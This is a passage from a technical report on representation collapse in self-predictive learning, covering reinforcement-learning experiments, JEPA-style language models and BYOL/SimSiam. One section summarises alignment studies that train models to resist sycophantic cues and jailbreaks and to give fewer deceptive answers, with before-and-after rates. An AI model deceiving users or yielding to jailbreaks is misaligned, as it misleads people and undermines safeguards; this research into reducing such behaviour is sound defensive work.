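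Self-prediction with an EMA target clearly improved performance over 500,000 steps, compared with the same agent without an auxiliary loss, on every task except Humanoid, which has the largest observations.

The second set of tests covered 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent sees only a patch of 7 × 7 cells and receives a reward only when it completes the task. A recurrent network compresses what the agent has seen so far into a representation with a maximum rank of 128. On average across the tasks, the representation kept its rank with EMA targets but lost rank with detached and online targets, ending lowest with online targets.

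The agent with no auxiliary loss also lost rank, so the similarity loss cannot be the only cause of collapse in these tasks. Ni and colleagues say this is expected when rewards are sparse. A nearly flat value function provides little training signal for the encoder to keep most distinctions. The λ = 0 baseline recommended above for monitoring may therefore be collapsing too.

The loss of rank with detached targets is more surprising, because Ni and colleagues prove that a stop-gradient preserves rank in a linear model, whether the targets are detached or EMA. But their proof leaves out the reinforcement learning loss and assumes that the latent model is always fully adapted to the encoder. The experiment includes that loss, and its latent model is not always fully adapted.

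In MiniGrid, agents trained with self-prediction earned significantly higher returns on average than agents trained with no auxiliary loss. Agents trained to predict the next observation did better still. A constant encoder cannot predict the next observation, and MiniGrid's observations are small and free of noise, so they contain little irrelevant detail to predict.

Ni and colleagues also compared joint training with a two-part scheme in which the encoder learns from reward prediction and self-prediction, but not from the value loss. Joint training did much better. One plausible reason is that the reward is zero on almost every step of these tasks, while the value rises gradually as the agent approaches its goal. The value loss could therefore train the encoder to distinguish situations that the reward loss does not separate.

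Discarding some information is useful in reinforcement learning too. When Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 dimensions of random noise to the MuJoCo observations, agents that predicted the next observation deteriorated much faster than self-predicting ones. Noise is unpredictable, so a self-predicting encoder does better if it leaves the noise out. The agent without an auxiliary loss did worse than both, which surprised the researchers because it didn't have to predict the noise.

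### A guarantee at zero loss

Yu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a task loss does prevent harmful collapse, even with online targets. They call the result the *No Unhealthy Representation Collapse* theorem. The environment must be deterministic, meaning that the observation and the action together fix the next observation. A head h predicts some function p of the observation, such as the reward. Training must bring both losses to zero, so that for every observation o and action a

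g(f(o), a) = f(o′) and h(f(o)) = p(o)

The theorem implies that two observations then have different representations if p differs between them, or if the same sequence of actions would lead from them to observations where p differs.

The proof marks pairs of observations in rounds. The first round marks every pair whose observations have different values of p. Each later round marks every pair from which some action leads to an already marked pair, and the process stops when a round marks no new pairs.

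Pairs from the first round must have different representations, because the head would otherwise give both observations the same output and be wrong about one of them. Pairs from later rounds must also have different representations. If two observations in such a pair had the same representation, the latent model would predict the same next representation for both after the action that leads to a marked pair. But the observations in that marked pair are already known to have different representations, so one prediction would be wrong and the loss would not be zero.

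Yu and colleagues illustrate this with images that contain between zero and eight objects. An action adds or removes one object, and the reward is 1 if there are exactly four objects and 0 otherwise. Although the reward has only two values, the theorem implies that all nine counts keep distinct representations. For example, images with three and five objects both have a reward of 0, but adding an object to each gives four and six objects, which have different rewards. The table covers all 36 pairs of counts.

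| Actions needed to tell a pair apart | Example | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 7 objects | 8 |
| 1 | 3 and 5 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 and 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 and 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 and 8 | 1 |

The shape, colour and position of the objects never affect the reward, so the theorem doesn't protect them.

Yu and colleagues trained the model on transitions from random actions, with the reward as the function p. In a plot, 256 representations formed nine clusters, one for each number of objects from zero to eight. A decoder reconstructing the images from the representations could not recover the objects' shape, colour or position. When only the reward loss trained the encoder, the representations formed roughly three groups: zero to two objects, three to five, and six to eight. Yu and colleagues say that with the latent loss alone, all representations collapse into one cluster, but they cite earlier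 work for this and do not plot a run of their own.

Together, the latent and reward losses kept distinctions that neither kept alone. The latent loss would erase everything by itself, but combined with the reward loss it carried information from the reward back to images several actions away. The comparison with the reward loss alone is not quite fair, because that run didn't converge at the normal learning rate and used a rate thirty times lower.

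The theorem shows that some pairs can't merge, but not that the other pairs must. Yu and colleagues saw compact clusters spread into large blobs during some of the training. They used the true counts to find the moments when the clusters were tightest, and their plots show those moments. The nine clusters are therefore the best case, and training may not end with them.

The environment also breaks the assumption of determinism, because the objects move to random positions at every step. This doesn't matter when p is the reward, since an encoder that ignores position can still bring both losses to zero. In another run, p was a fixed random function of the whole image with 256 outputs. The decoder could then recover position and some of the shape and colour, as Yu and colleagues had expected. But the losses could not both reach zero in that run, because the encoder needed position to compute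 p and could not predict the next position. The result is encouraging evidence, but it doesn't test the theorem directly because the run didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

A version of the theorem for limited data shows why exploration matters. It covers only differences that appear in the recorded transitions, and telling two images apart by their consequences requires data on the same action from both. If the agent never records a reward, p is constant and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any two images keep different representations. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by letting each episode continue for one step after the agent reached four objects. Otherwise, the training data would never have included a reward of 1.

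### Why the guarantee and the failures are compatible

The theorem describes a model with zero loss, while Ni and colleagues measured what training reached. The earlier theory in *DeepMDP* helps to show how much the difference matters, because it also covers losses above zero. For two states s₁ and s₂ with the same representation, Gelada and colleagues prove that

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)| ≤ (L_R + γK·L_P)/(1 − γ) · (1/d(s₁) + 1/d(s₂))

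Here V is the true value under a given policy, and L_R and L_P are the average errors in predicting the reward and the next representation. K limits how steeply the model's values change with the representation, and d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. If both errors are zero, states with different values cannot share a representation.

However, the bound can be loose even when the errors are small. A collapsed encoder for the robot on the track predicts its next representation perfectly, and always predicting a reward of zero gives an average reward error of only 0.001. The robot spends 0.1% of its time at each position, so the bound allows values to differ by 0.1 × 2,000 = 200. The true values differ by at most about 1, so the bound does not rule out complete collapse here.

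A representation can also have low rank without violating the theorem. An encoder for the counting images could place the nine counts at positions 0 through 8 on a line. The latent model would add or subtract one, stopping at the ends, and the head would output 1 at position 4. Both losses would be zero, although the representation varies in only one direction. The theorem also sets no minimum distance between the points, so they could be a millionth of a unit apart if the other networks were sensitive enough. In MuJoCo, agents with lower-rank representations also had lower returns, which suggests that they had lost useful information or had made it hard to use.

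Training may also take a long time to approach zero loss. Gelada and colleagues report that competition between the reward and transition losses kept their model in local minima for a significant time before it learned a good representation. The two-weight model had a similar long plateau, during which it looked collapsed, but it eventually recovered.

Online targets cause a further problem when the next observation is partly random. Even the best latent model then has an error equal to the variance of the next representation around its prediction. An encoder that receives gradients through the target can reduce this error by discarding whatever the model cannot predict. This helps when the discarded information is noise, but it is harmful if the reward depends on it.

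### When self-prediction helps

A predictive loss can counteract the collapse that uninformative rewards cause. Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, trained agents to find a hidden reward in an 8 × 8 grid. Without an auxiliary loss, more of the encoder's output units stayed inactive throughout the task, and the representations of different positions remained more alike. With a predictive loss, agents learned faster and could do the task with a smaller representation.

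However, their predictive loss includes a term that pushes the representations of randomly chosen observations apart, so a constant encoder doesn't minimize it. Agents trained with only this term separated positions better than agents without any auxiliary loss, but they did not learn as well with small representations. This term therefore provides at least part of the protection against collapse, while prediction helps separately by organising the representation according to which positions are neighbours.

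That benefit vanished as Fang and Stachenfeld made the transitions more random. When they froze the encoder and then scrambled the connections between positions, agents trained with the full predictive loss adapted less well than agents trained with the push alone.

In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) examined why self-prediction often works well alongside value learning but badly by itself. In their linear model, self-prediction alone favours features that change slowly and predictably. Such features may describe a background process unrelated to the reward.

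TD learning favors features that matter to the reward, which self-prediction alone does not. Voelcker and colleagues prove that the combined TD and self-prediction loss has a stationary point with no error in the value function if the reward depends on few enough of the environment's characteristic patterns. At such a point the features predict their own future exactly, so the self-prediction loss does not change them. A reconstruction loss, by contrast, pulls the encoder away from the best features for the value function when the reward depends on patterns that explain little of the observations.

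The proof shows that a good solution exists, but not that training finds it. The proof also assumes the conditions under which a stop-gradient preserves rank, so it cannot show that rewards prevent collapse.

The experiments used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 30 runs per setting. When value learning and an auxiliary loss trained the encoder together, self-prediction beat reconstruction in three of the five games, and neither auxiliary loss did worse than ordinary value learning. When only the auxiliary loss trained the encoder, reconstruction was clearly better, and self-prediction failed to learn any relevant features in several cases. Joint training usually helped, but in Seaquest, the game with the sparsest rewards, reconstruction alone did much better than reconstruction combined with value learning, and it matched self-prediction combined with value learning.

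When Voelcker and colleagues added random noise to the observations, self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. When they added screens from another game instead, no method had a clear advantage, and several runs learned nothing. This fits the linear theory, because the other game's screens are partly predictable, so self-prediction doesn't train the encoder to ignore them.

More recent work on robot control suggests that the benefit also depends on the amount of data. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) added an auxiliary loss to an agent that learns only from data collected with its current policy. The loss had a small effect overall, but the effect grew when each update used fewer samples.

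### World models in 2026

Much current work on self-prediction concerns *world models*, which predict the consequences of actions so that an agent can plan. Many of these models train without rewards, so something else must prevent collapse. *No Gaussian Required* (2026), for example, aims at planning without reward labels. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) add a term that encourages high entropy, so that representations spread out. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes existing JEPA methods as highly prone to collapse and uses a penalty on the distribution of the representations.

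Some researchers add information about values or the state of the task, but mainly to make planning easier. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) describes two such approaches. One makes distances between representations reflect how hard it is to reach a goal, as measured by a value function. The other matches those distances to recorded differences in task state and needs no rewards. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) takes the first approach, but still lists variance and covariance penalties or an EMA target as the standard ways to prevent collapse.

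*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) describes an agent that learns from rewards and also has several safeguards against collapse. Alongside value learning, the agent is trained on self-prediction, next-observation prediction and short-term value prediction. A constant encoder would fail at predicting observations even if the agent had never received a reward. Separate target networks provide the targets for self-prediction, and an *adapter*, a small network between the shared representation and the self-prediction loss, keeps that loss from constraining the representation directly.

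## Does next-token prediction prevent collapse in language models?

Most language models learn by *next-token prediction*. At each position in a text, the model estimates the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the task loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the token that actually follows. Like the collapsed animal classifier, a model with the same representation at every position could only output overall frequencies, in this case of tokens, so its loss would be high at almost every position. Because the loss is computed at each position, the model gets far more feedback than a robot that receives one reward per lap.

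The token loss is therefore a strong safeguard against complete collapse. But a similarity loss on text usually acts on a single vector that summarises the whole text, and the token loss may hardly constrain that vector.

### What the token loss protects

Let h(c) be the representation of a context c (the text so far) and wᵥ a learned vector for token v. The model scores each token by the inner product ⟨h(c), wᵥ⟩. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, split the loss for the correct next token y into two parts:

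L_token = −⟨h(c), w_y⟩ + log Σᵥ exp⟨h(c), wᵥ⟩

The first part pulls the context vector towards the vector of its next token. By itself it would allow collapse, because it falls without limit if all context and token vectors point the same way and grow. Balestriero and LeCun call the second part the anti-collapse term. It rises with the score of every token, so raising all scores equally does not lower the loss.

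Suppose a vocabulary has two equally common tokens, with w = +1 and w = −1. If h is 0 for every context, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If h is 2 before the first token and −2 before the second, the loss is 0.02. More generally, two contexts with the same representation get the same prediction. If they are equally common and always continue differently, merging them adds about 0.69 to the loss at each of those positions. A labelled photo gives the encoder one target, but a document of 500 tokens gives it 499, so collapse would erase many such distinctions.

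The token loss preserves the information in h but not its scale. Balestriero and LeCun point out that the best solution to this loss is unique only up to an invertible linear map. A similarity loss could therefore shrink h along one direction while the token vectors grew to match, as the head did in the two-weight model. Effective rank can fall this way without changing any prediction or the token loss. Weight decay limits the compensation, as does the common practice of using the same token vectors for input and output.

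### Which vectors it may leave unprotected

Developers often summarise a text by the final layer's vector at its last token. A left-to-right model uses that vector only to predict the next token. If the same end marker follows every text, the best prediction is always the same, so the vector could be constant without raising the prediction loss. Earlier positions and layers would still hold the information about the text.

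Another common summary is the *pooled* embedding, which averages the vectors of all tokens. If one sentence has token vectors with components +1 and −1 along some direction, and another has +3 and −3, both average to 0 along that direction. So the pooled embedding can collapse even when the token vectors differ.

The joint loss does not rule out the summary vector collapsing while the other vectors stay intact, though this may be hard for a real network to learn because it computes every position with the same weights. A low token loss therefore does not prove that the summary vector is intact.

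### A text model without a token loss

Dinh and Vo's text model, mentioned earlier for its misleading rank on training data, had no token loss. It predicted the representations of short hidden stretches of a sentence from the visible words, and its only loss was the squared distance between the predicted and target representations.

The best prediction under squared distance is the average of all possible targets. Suppose the visible text is "The soup was too ___", the missing word is equally likely to be "hot" or "cold", and the encoder represents these words as +1 and −1. The best prediction is 0, which represents neither word, and the squared error is 1. If the encoder moves the two words to +0.1 and −0.1, the error falls to 0.01, and if it gives both words the same value, the error is zero.

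Next-token prediction doesn't reward a model for giving two words the same representation. If "hot" and "cold" are equally likely after "The soup was too", the best prediction is 50% for each, with a loss of 0.69 nats however far apart their representations are. Merging them would raise the loss on the words that follow, since "The soup was too hot, so she" and "The soup was too cold, so she" continue differently.

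In general, if m is the average target for a given context, the expected error of a prediction ẑ splits into

E‖ẑ − z‖² = E‖ẑ − m‖² + E‖z − m‖²

A better predictor reduces only the first term. The second term, the variance of the target given the context, falls only if the representations change. Dinh and Vo argue that this variance is large for text and small for images, where neighbouring patches narrow down what a hidden patch can contain.

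The argument has a gap because the encoder received no direct gradient for moving "hot" and "cold" together. The targets came from a moving-average copy of the encoder, and no gradient flowed through that copy. Under the drive-and-decay model of De Melo Costa and colleagues, the two words could still move together indirectly. If the visible words reveal little about the target, the driving force is weak and decay can overcome it.

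Dinh and Vo trained an image JEPA on 100,000 photos and a text JEPA on 100,000 English sentences, with the same training schedule and the same kind of target, though the image encoder has 32 layers and the text encoder 24. A lower-bound estimate of how much information the context carries about the target rose steadily for images but stayed below 0.35 nats for text. At step 9,340, the text model's held-out loss spiked. Its effective rank on held-out text later collapsed, and the mean cosine between sentences rose to about 1.0. The image model kept its rank, and its mean cosine stayed clearly below 1.

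Dinh and Vo found that low predictability appeared before the loss of rank, and they conclude that the low predictability caused the collapse. That order is less certain in five repeat runs on other text samples, where the rank was already very low for the first five epochs and the mean cosine was close to 1 for nearly all of training. The low predictability could have resulted from an encoder that barely distinguished between sentences. The target variances they compare are also not directly comparable, because they measured variance in text by inserting other plausible words and in images by making small pixel changes.

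A further experiment by Dinh and Vo gives better evidence about the token loss. They trained several models of the same architecture on three million sentences, froze them and fitted classifiers to their features. BERT, which predicts hidden tokens, reached 81.9% accuracy on a two-class film review test and 59.7% on a three-class logical inference test. The text JEPA scored at chance on both, with 50.0% and 33.3%.

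BYOL, which also has no token loss, scored near chance too when both views had hidden words. It reached 61.8% and 44.0% when one view was the full sentence and the other had some words replaced. This fits the ambiguity explanation, because replacement leaves less to guess. VICReg and Barlow Twins, which penalise collapse directly, got 59% to 64% on the film reviews, so avoiding collapse was evidently not enough to match BERT.

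### LLM-JEPA: the plain similarity loss with a token loss

BERT had no similarity loss, so it doesn't show what happens when the two losses compete. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, combined them. Their views are a description in plain language and the code that implements it, such as "lines ending with a vowel" and the matching regular expression (a formula for a text pattern). The loss is

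L = L_token + λ · d(Pred(Enc(text)), Enc(code))

where Enc takes the final layer's vector at the last token and d is a distance based on cosine similarity. An attention mask prevents the two views from seeing each other.

The language model serves as its own predictor. Huang and colleagues append k special tokens to the description so that the model's layers process it further, and they use the vector at the last special token as the prediction. If k is 0, there is no predictor, and the loss compares the two embeddings directly.

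Gradients flow through both views, including the target. With k = 0, LLM-JEPA therefore has none of the usual safeguards against collapse and trains on only the plain similarity loss from the start of this report plus a token loss. This setup is the most direct test of whether the token loss is enough to prevent collapse.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models and tried every combination of k from 0 to 4 with λ = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The table gives the results for the best setting in each case, averaged over five seeds.

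| Model | Task | Token loss only | Both losses | λ | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Regular expressions | 57.3% | 71.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Regular expressions | 33.7% | 43.1% | 2 | 4 |
| OpenELM-1.1B | Regular expressions | 12.1% | 25.4% | 4 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | Regular expressions | 87.1% | 87.5% | 2 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | School maths (GSM8K) | 32.4% | 36.4% | 0.5 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Database queries (Spider) | 47.5% | 50.6% | 1 | 3 |

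Huang and colleagues first tuned the learning rate for the token loss alone, then chose from twenty settings for the joint loss. This extra choice somewhat favours the joint loss in the comparison. It could explain the smallest gains but is unlikely to explain a gain of 14 points. They report no clear pattern in which settings work best.

They also compared the token loss during fine-tuning with and without the similarity loss. The two curves overlapped, so the similarity loss evidently did not damage next-token prediction. However, accuracy was 52% with the token loss alone and 71% with both losses. Average token loss can miss such a difference because a regular expression counts as correct only if every token is right.

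A different experiment varied the weights of both losses, with k = 0 throughout.

| Weight of token loss | Weight of similarity loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 57.3% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 66.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 67.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 70.4% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 45.8% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0% |

With equal weights, the plain similarity loss helped. At ten times the weight of the token loss, it made accuracy lower than without it, and at a hundred times the model was useless. Without any token loss, the model produced only empty output. Dinh and Vo cite this last result to support their theory, but it doesn't establish that the representations collapsed. Accuracy here requires writing out a full expression, and a model can lose that ability because its output layer no longer fits its representations.

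The ratio at which the similarity loss becomes harmful depends heavily on the data. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions with short answers, Huang and colleagues used λ = 1,024, also with k = 0, and accuracy rose from 20.1% to 21.6%.

The form of the distance also matters. On regular expressions, mean squared error did almost as well as cosine similarity (70.6%), but plain Euclidean distance scored 2.2%. The two formulas differ mainly in the size of their gradients. For vectors of 2,048 numbers that differ by 1 in each, the gradient of the Euclidean distance has size 1 and that of the mean squared error 0.04. If they differ by only 0.1, the first is still 1, while the second falls to 0.004. A gradient that doesn't shrink as the vectors approach each other can remove a signal entirely, as the threshold in the two-weight model showed. Collapse is therefore a likely explanation for the 2.2%,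 though the accuracy alone can't confirm it.

With a contrastive loss, which pushes different pairs apart, the model scored 34.4%, well below its score with the token loss alone. The temperature, which controls how strongly the loss separates close neighbours, was a standard value from other work, so tuning it might have helped. Still, a lack of protection against collapse was clearly not the main problem on this task.

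### Structure or partial collapse?

To see how the embeddings changed, Huang and colleagues subtracted each code embedding from its text embedding and computed the singular values of the differences. They also fitted a linear map from text embeddings to code embeddings and measured its error.

| Model | Average of the 100 largest singular values | Error of the linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 310.7 | 3,953 |
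| Token loss only | 341.8 | 3,035 |
| Both losses, k = 1 | 94.8 | 4.5 |
| Both losses, k = 0 | 16.8 | 4.0 |

They conclude that training confined the relation between text and code to a narrow subspace and made it nearly linear, and they suggest that this structure may explain the higher accuracy.

Neither measurement can rule out collapse. If every description and every piece of code had the same embedding, all the differences would be zero and a linear map would fit perfectly. Both measurements also depend on scale, so shorter vectors would reduce them too. The paper's two-dimensional t-SNE plots show orderly clusters of text and code, but t-SNE doesn't preserve distances and can spread out nearly identical points.

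The accuracy gains show that the model kept what it needs to write code. They are weaker evidence about the last-token embeddings, because the model can use all the earlier tokens when it writes. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues trained a model from scratch on paraphrases with both losses and then fine-tuned it on the token loss alone. Its accuracy on film reviews was 57.8%, compared with 56.6% without the similarity loss in pretraining. The gain is small and neither score is far above chance, but the result is some evidence against serious damage.

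Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), in *ER-JEPA*, repeated the regular-expression experiment. The cosine between a description and its code was close to 1 even for examples the model got wrong, and some correct answers became wrong later in training. When they replayed earlier training pairs, the model got more answers right, although the cosines were slightly lower. So near-perfect alignment doesn't mean the embedding captures the details of the expression. Their results also varied a lot. LLM-JEPA averaged 68.8% at the largest training budget, but a version with extra training tokens averaged 62.3%, with a standard deviation of 20.8 points over five seeds. Some of those runs must have failed badly, whether through collapse or overfitting.

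The evidence so far is consistent with either useful structure or a partial collapse that does not hurt performance on these tasks. Computing the singular values of the text embeddings themselves would help distinguish between them, as would testing whether each description is closer to its own code than to other code.

### DLLM-JEPA: a measured rank, but several safeguards

Nam (2026) measured rank in *DLLM-JEPA*, a method for masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. The task loss is the cross-entropy of the hidden tokens, so it is about as dense as next-token prediction.

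Each text supplies two views, one with 20% of its tokens hidden and one with 70%. The model pools the token vectors of the first view into one embedding, and a separate predictor uses it to estimate the pooled embedding of the second view. A moving-average copy of the model produces this target embedding, and no gradient flows through the copy. The similarity loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and target embeddings.

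Nam fine-tuned two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on four tasks. On GSM8K with gentle training settings, the larger model's average accuracy over three seeds was 65.2% without the similarity loss and 67.1% with it. With more aggressive settings, the average was 55.1% without the loss and 58.1% with it, but accuracy without the loss varied by almost nine points between seeds.

For the larger model, Nam summarises the effective rank of the pooled embeddings as 42 to 44 after fine-tuning, compared with 42 to 43 for the pretrained model. In the detailed results, runs with the similarity loss ranged only from 41.8 to 42.4, and the 44.0 came from a run without it. The standard deviation and the cosines between texts also hardly changed.

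These numbers rule out a severe collapse on the texts tested. However, 100 texts are too few to estimate rank reliably in 4,096 dimensions. The texts also came from Wikipedia, while the fine-tuning data were maths problems, so a collapse limited to maths problems could have gone unnoticed. The formula, (Σσ)²/Σσ² for singular values σ, differs from the entropy formula used earlier, which makes the values hard to compare with other studies.

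The experiment can't show that the token loss was sufficient to prevent collapse, because the model also had a predictor, a stop-gradient and a moving-average target. When Nam removed the predictor in one test, accuracy with four worked examples in the prompt fell from 61.3% to 44.4%. That was slightly above the 42.6% without a similarity loss. Hiding 20% of the tokens in both views gave 42.5%. These are single runs, and none removed the moving-average target or the token loss.

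LLM-JEPA relied on the token loss alone but did not measure the embeddings' own spectrum. DLLM-JEPA did measure it, but also used the extra safeguards, so its result does not isolate the effect of the token loss.

### Similarity losses in alignment research

Some alignment researchers use similarity losses to change how a language model behaves. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, wanted models to answer the same way whether or not a prompt contains a misleading cue. One view is a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question. The other is the same prompt with an addition, for instance that the user prefers a particular wrong answer. Their *activation consistency training* minimises

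L = E‖h(cued prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

averaged over layers and token positions. Here h is the internal state of the model in training, and h₀ is the state of the original model, whose weights stay fixed.

This loss doesn't favour collapse even without a token loss, because one side of the comparison is fixed. The original model has different internal states for different questions, so a constant state would match them badly. The model can still learn to ignore too much, such as an addition that matters to the answer, and Irpan and colleagues name this as a risk.

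Training diverged when Irpan and colleagues matched the states at all token positions, so they used only the shared tokens at the end of both prompts. They also multiplied the loss by 0.0001, since even small gradients on internal states could change behaviour a lot.

*Self-other overlap* has weaker protection. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, aimed to make models less deceptive by making them represent themselves and others more alike. They paired prompts such as "You intend to steal the vase" with the same sentence about a character called Bob, and minimised the mean squared difference between the model's activations on the two:

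L = mean squared error(A_self, A_other)

As defined, the loss compares activations from one attention layer on two prompts. Both activations come from the model being trained, so neither is fixed, and there is no added term to preserve general ability. The loss would be zero if the activation were the same for every prompt.

The table shows how each method affects the behaviour it targets and the model's general ability. For activation consistency, the two measures are the share of answers that resist a user's wrong suggestion and accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. For self-other overlap, they are the share of deceptive answers and the score on MT-Bench, which rates answers to open-ended questions out of 10.

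| Method | Model | Target behaviour, before → after | General ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation consistency | Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 64.0% resist | 61.0% → 58.6% |
| Activation consistency | Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 82.4% resist | 76.9% → 77.7% |
| Activation consistency | Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 73.3% resist | 65.9% → 66.5% |
| Activation consistency | Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 80.1% resist | 81.4% → 83.3% |
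| Activation consistency | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 86.7% resist | 90.3% → 87.8% |
| Self-other overlap | Mistral 7B | 73.6% → 17.3% deceptive | 7.26 → 7.3 |
| Self-other overlap | Gemma 2 27B | 100% → 9.4% deceptive | 8.81 → 8.4 |
| Self-other overlap | CalmeRys 78B | 100% → 2.7% deceptive | 8.96 → 8.5 |

None of these models lost its general abilities, although some scores fell by more than measurement error. The fixed target is a good explanation for this in activation consistency training. Self-other overlap training probably preserved these abilities because it was short and narrow. Fine-tuning all three models with five seeds each took about 65 minutes on one GPU and changed only small add-on matrices in the attention layers. The difference between self and other activations, averaged over the MLP layers (the parts between the attention layers), fell by 27% in Mistral and 47% in CalmeRys,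 so it remained far from zero.

Carauleanu and colleagues also tested whether the models still distinguished themselves from Bob. In a story where the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, the two smaller models always predicted correctly where Bob would look, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time, down from 100%. This single scenario would not reveal the loss of other distinctions between self and other, and longer training on the same loss could erase more of them.

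Irpan and colleagues also combined activation consistency with a token loss, in an experiment on *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests). The token loss trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to give its usual refusal despite the jailbreak. Jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after training on the token loss alone and 6.6% after training on both losses. The researchers suspect that the gradient of the token loss dominated, whereas the usual danger in joint training is that the auxiliary loss dominates.

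## How do stop-gradient, predictors and moving-average targets prevent collapse?

Activation consistency training takes its target from a frozen model, so it does not favour collapse. BYOL and SimSiam take their targets from the network being trained or from a moving-average copy of it, so a constant encoder would match the targets perfectly. Neither method normally collapses, however, and many of the joint-training systems described so far borrow parts from them.

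### The two algorithms

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced BYOL in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, and Chen and He simplified it to SimSiam a few months later. In the training step outlined below, f is the encoder with its projector and h is the predictor.

```
for each batch of images:
    a, b   = two random views of every image
    pa, pb = h(f(a)), h(f(b))
    ta, tb = target(a), target(b)      (stop-gradient)
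    loss   = average of -cos(pa, tb) and -cos(pb, ta)
    update f and h with the gradient of the loss
    SimSiam:  target = f
    BYOL:     target = τ · target + (1 − τ) · f
```

The methods differ mainly in the last two lines, where only BYOL averages past encoders. In BYOL's main runs, τ starts at 0.996, so each step initially moves the target's weights 0.4% of the way towards the encoder's, and τ then rises to 1 by the end of training.

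The BYOL and SimSiam papers each removed or changed one part at a time and measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%. The BYOL tests used 300 epochs of training and the SimSiam tests used 100.

| Method | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | None (τ starts at 0.99) | 72.5% |
| BYOL | τ starts at 0.999 | 69.8% |
| BYOL | τ starts at 0.9 | 68.4% |
| BYOL | Target never updated (τ = 1) | 18.8% |
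| BYOL | No averaging (τ = 0) | 0.3% |
| BYOL | No predictor | 0.2% |
| SimSiam | None | 67.7% |
| SimSiam | No stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | No predictor | 0.1% |

With τ = 1, the target stays a random network, so it can't collapse. A classifier on the random network's own features gets only 1.4% of images right, but a classifier on the features of a network trained to predict them gets 18.8%. This result motivated BYOL. If predicting a poor target produces a better representation, that representation can serve as the next target.

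With τ = 0, BYOL is almost the same algorithm as SimSiam, yet it fails. Grill and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.3% in one table and 5.5% in two others, so it is unclear how badly. A likely reason for the failure is how fast the predictor learns, as explained below.

Chen and He also ruled out some other explanations for why SimSiam doesn't collapse. Removing batch normalisation from the projector and predictor lowered its accuracy to 34.6% but did not cause collapse, while removing the stop-gradient caused collapse even with the usual batch normalisation. SimSiam also did not collapse with a different similarity function, or with a loss in which only one view predicts the other.

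The predictor has to be only on the branch that does not supply the target. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) reports 66.62% accuracy for SimSiam but 1% for each of three other arrangements: no predictor, a predictor on both branches, and a predictor only on the branch that supplies the target.

### Why neither part is enough alone

The two-weight model from earlier, with encoder output z = wx and view noise of variance σ², shows what each part does. Now give the predictor a single weight h, so that the similarity loss between views x and x′ becomes E(hwx − wx′)². For any w other than zero, this loss is lowest at

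h = 1/(1 + σ²)

The predictor shrinks its input because part of what it sees is noise that the other view doesn't share. With a stop-gradient on wx′, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is

2hw[(1 + σ²)h − 1]

which is zero at the best h. The table compares the four combinations per unit of λ. The last two columns use σ² = 0.5 and a weight decay of μ = 0.1 on the task head, as before.

| Stop-gradient | Best predictor | Similarity gradient on w | Critical λ | Task error at λ = 9 |
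|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4σ²w | 10 | 0.93 |
| No | Yes | 2w[(1 + σ²) − 1/(1 + σ²)] | 12 | 0.83 |
| Yes | No | 2σ²w | 20 | 0.63 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | None | 0.33 |

A stop-gradient alone only halves the pull towards zero, which here doubles the critical λ. A predictor alone helps even less, because the encoder can still make the target easier to predict by shrinking it. With both, the similarity loss does not pull on w, and the task error stays at the noise floor for any λ.

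The predictor and the stop-gradient together exactly cancel the force that would shrink w, because of how least squares works. When the predictor h is at its best value, the remaining error hwx − wx′ is uncorrelated with x, since otherwise a different h would fit better. The gradient that reaches the encoder through the predictor is proportional to this correlation, so it vanishes. At σ² = 0.5 the loss is still 0.83w², and a smaller w would reduce it, but the gradient for that reduction comes entirely through the target branch, where the stop-gradient blocks it.

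A moving average alone only delays collapse. Suppose there is no predictor and the target has its own weight, which slowly follows the encoder's weight w. For a fixed target weight, w settles at 1/(1 + σ²) of that weight, or two thirds at σ² = 0.5. The target then moves towards this smaller value, which makes w shrink again. With τ = 0.99, the target loses about a third of a percent per step, so after 300 steps it has 37% of its original size. If the predictor is at its best value, w settles at the target's weight and the shrinking stops.

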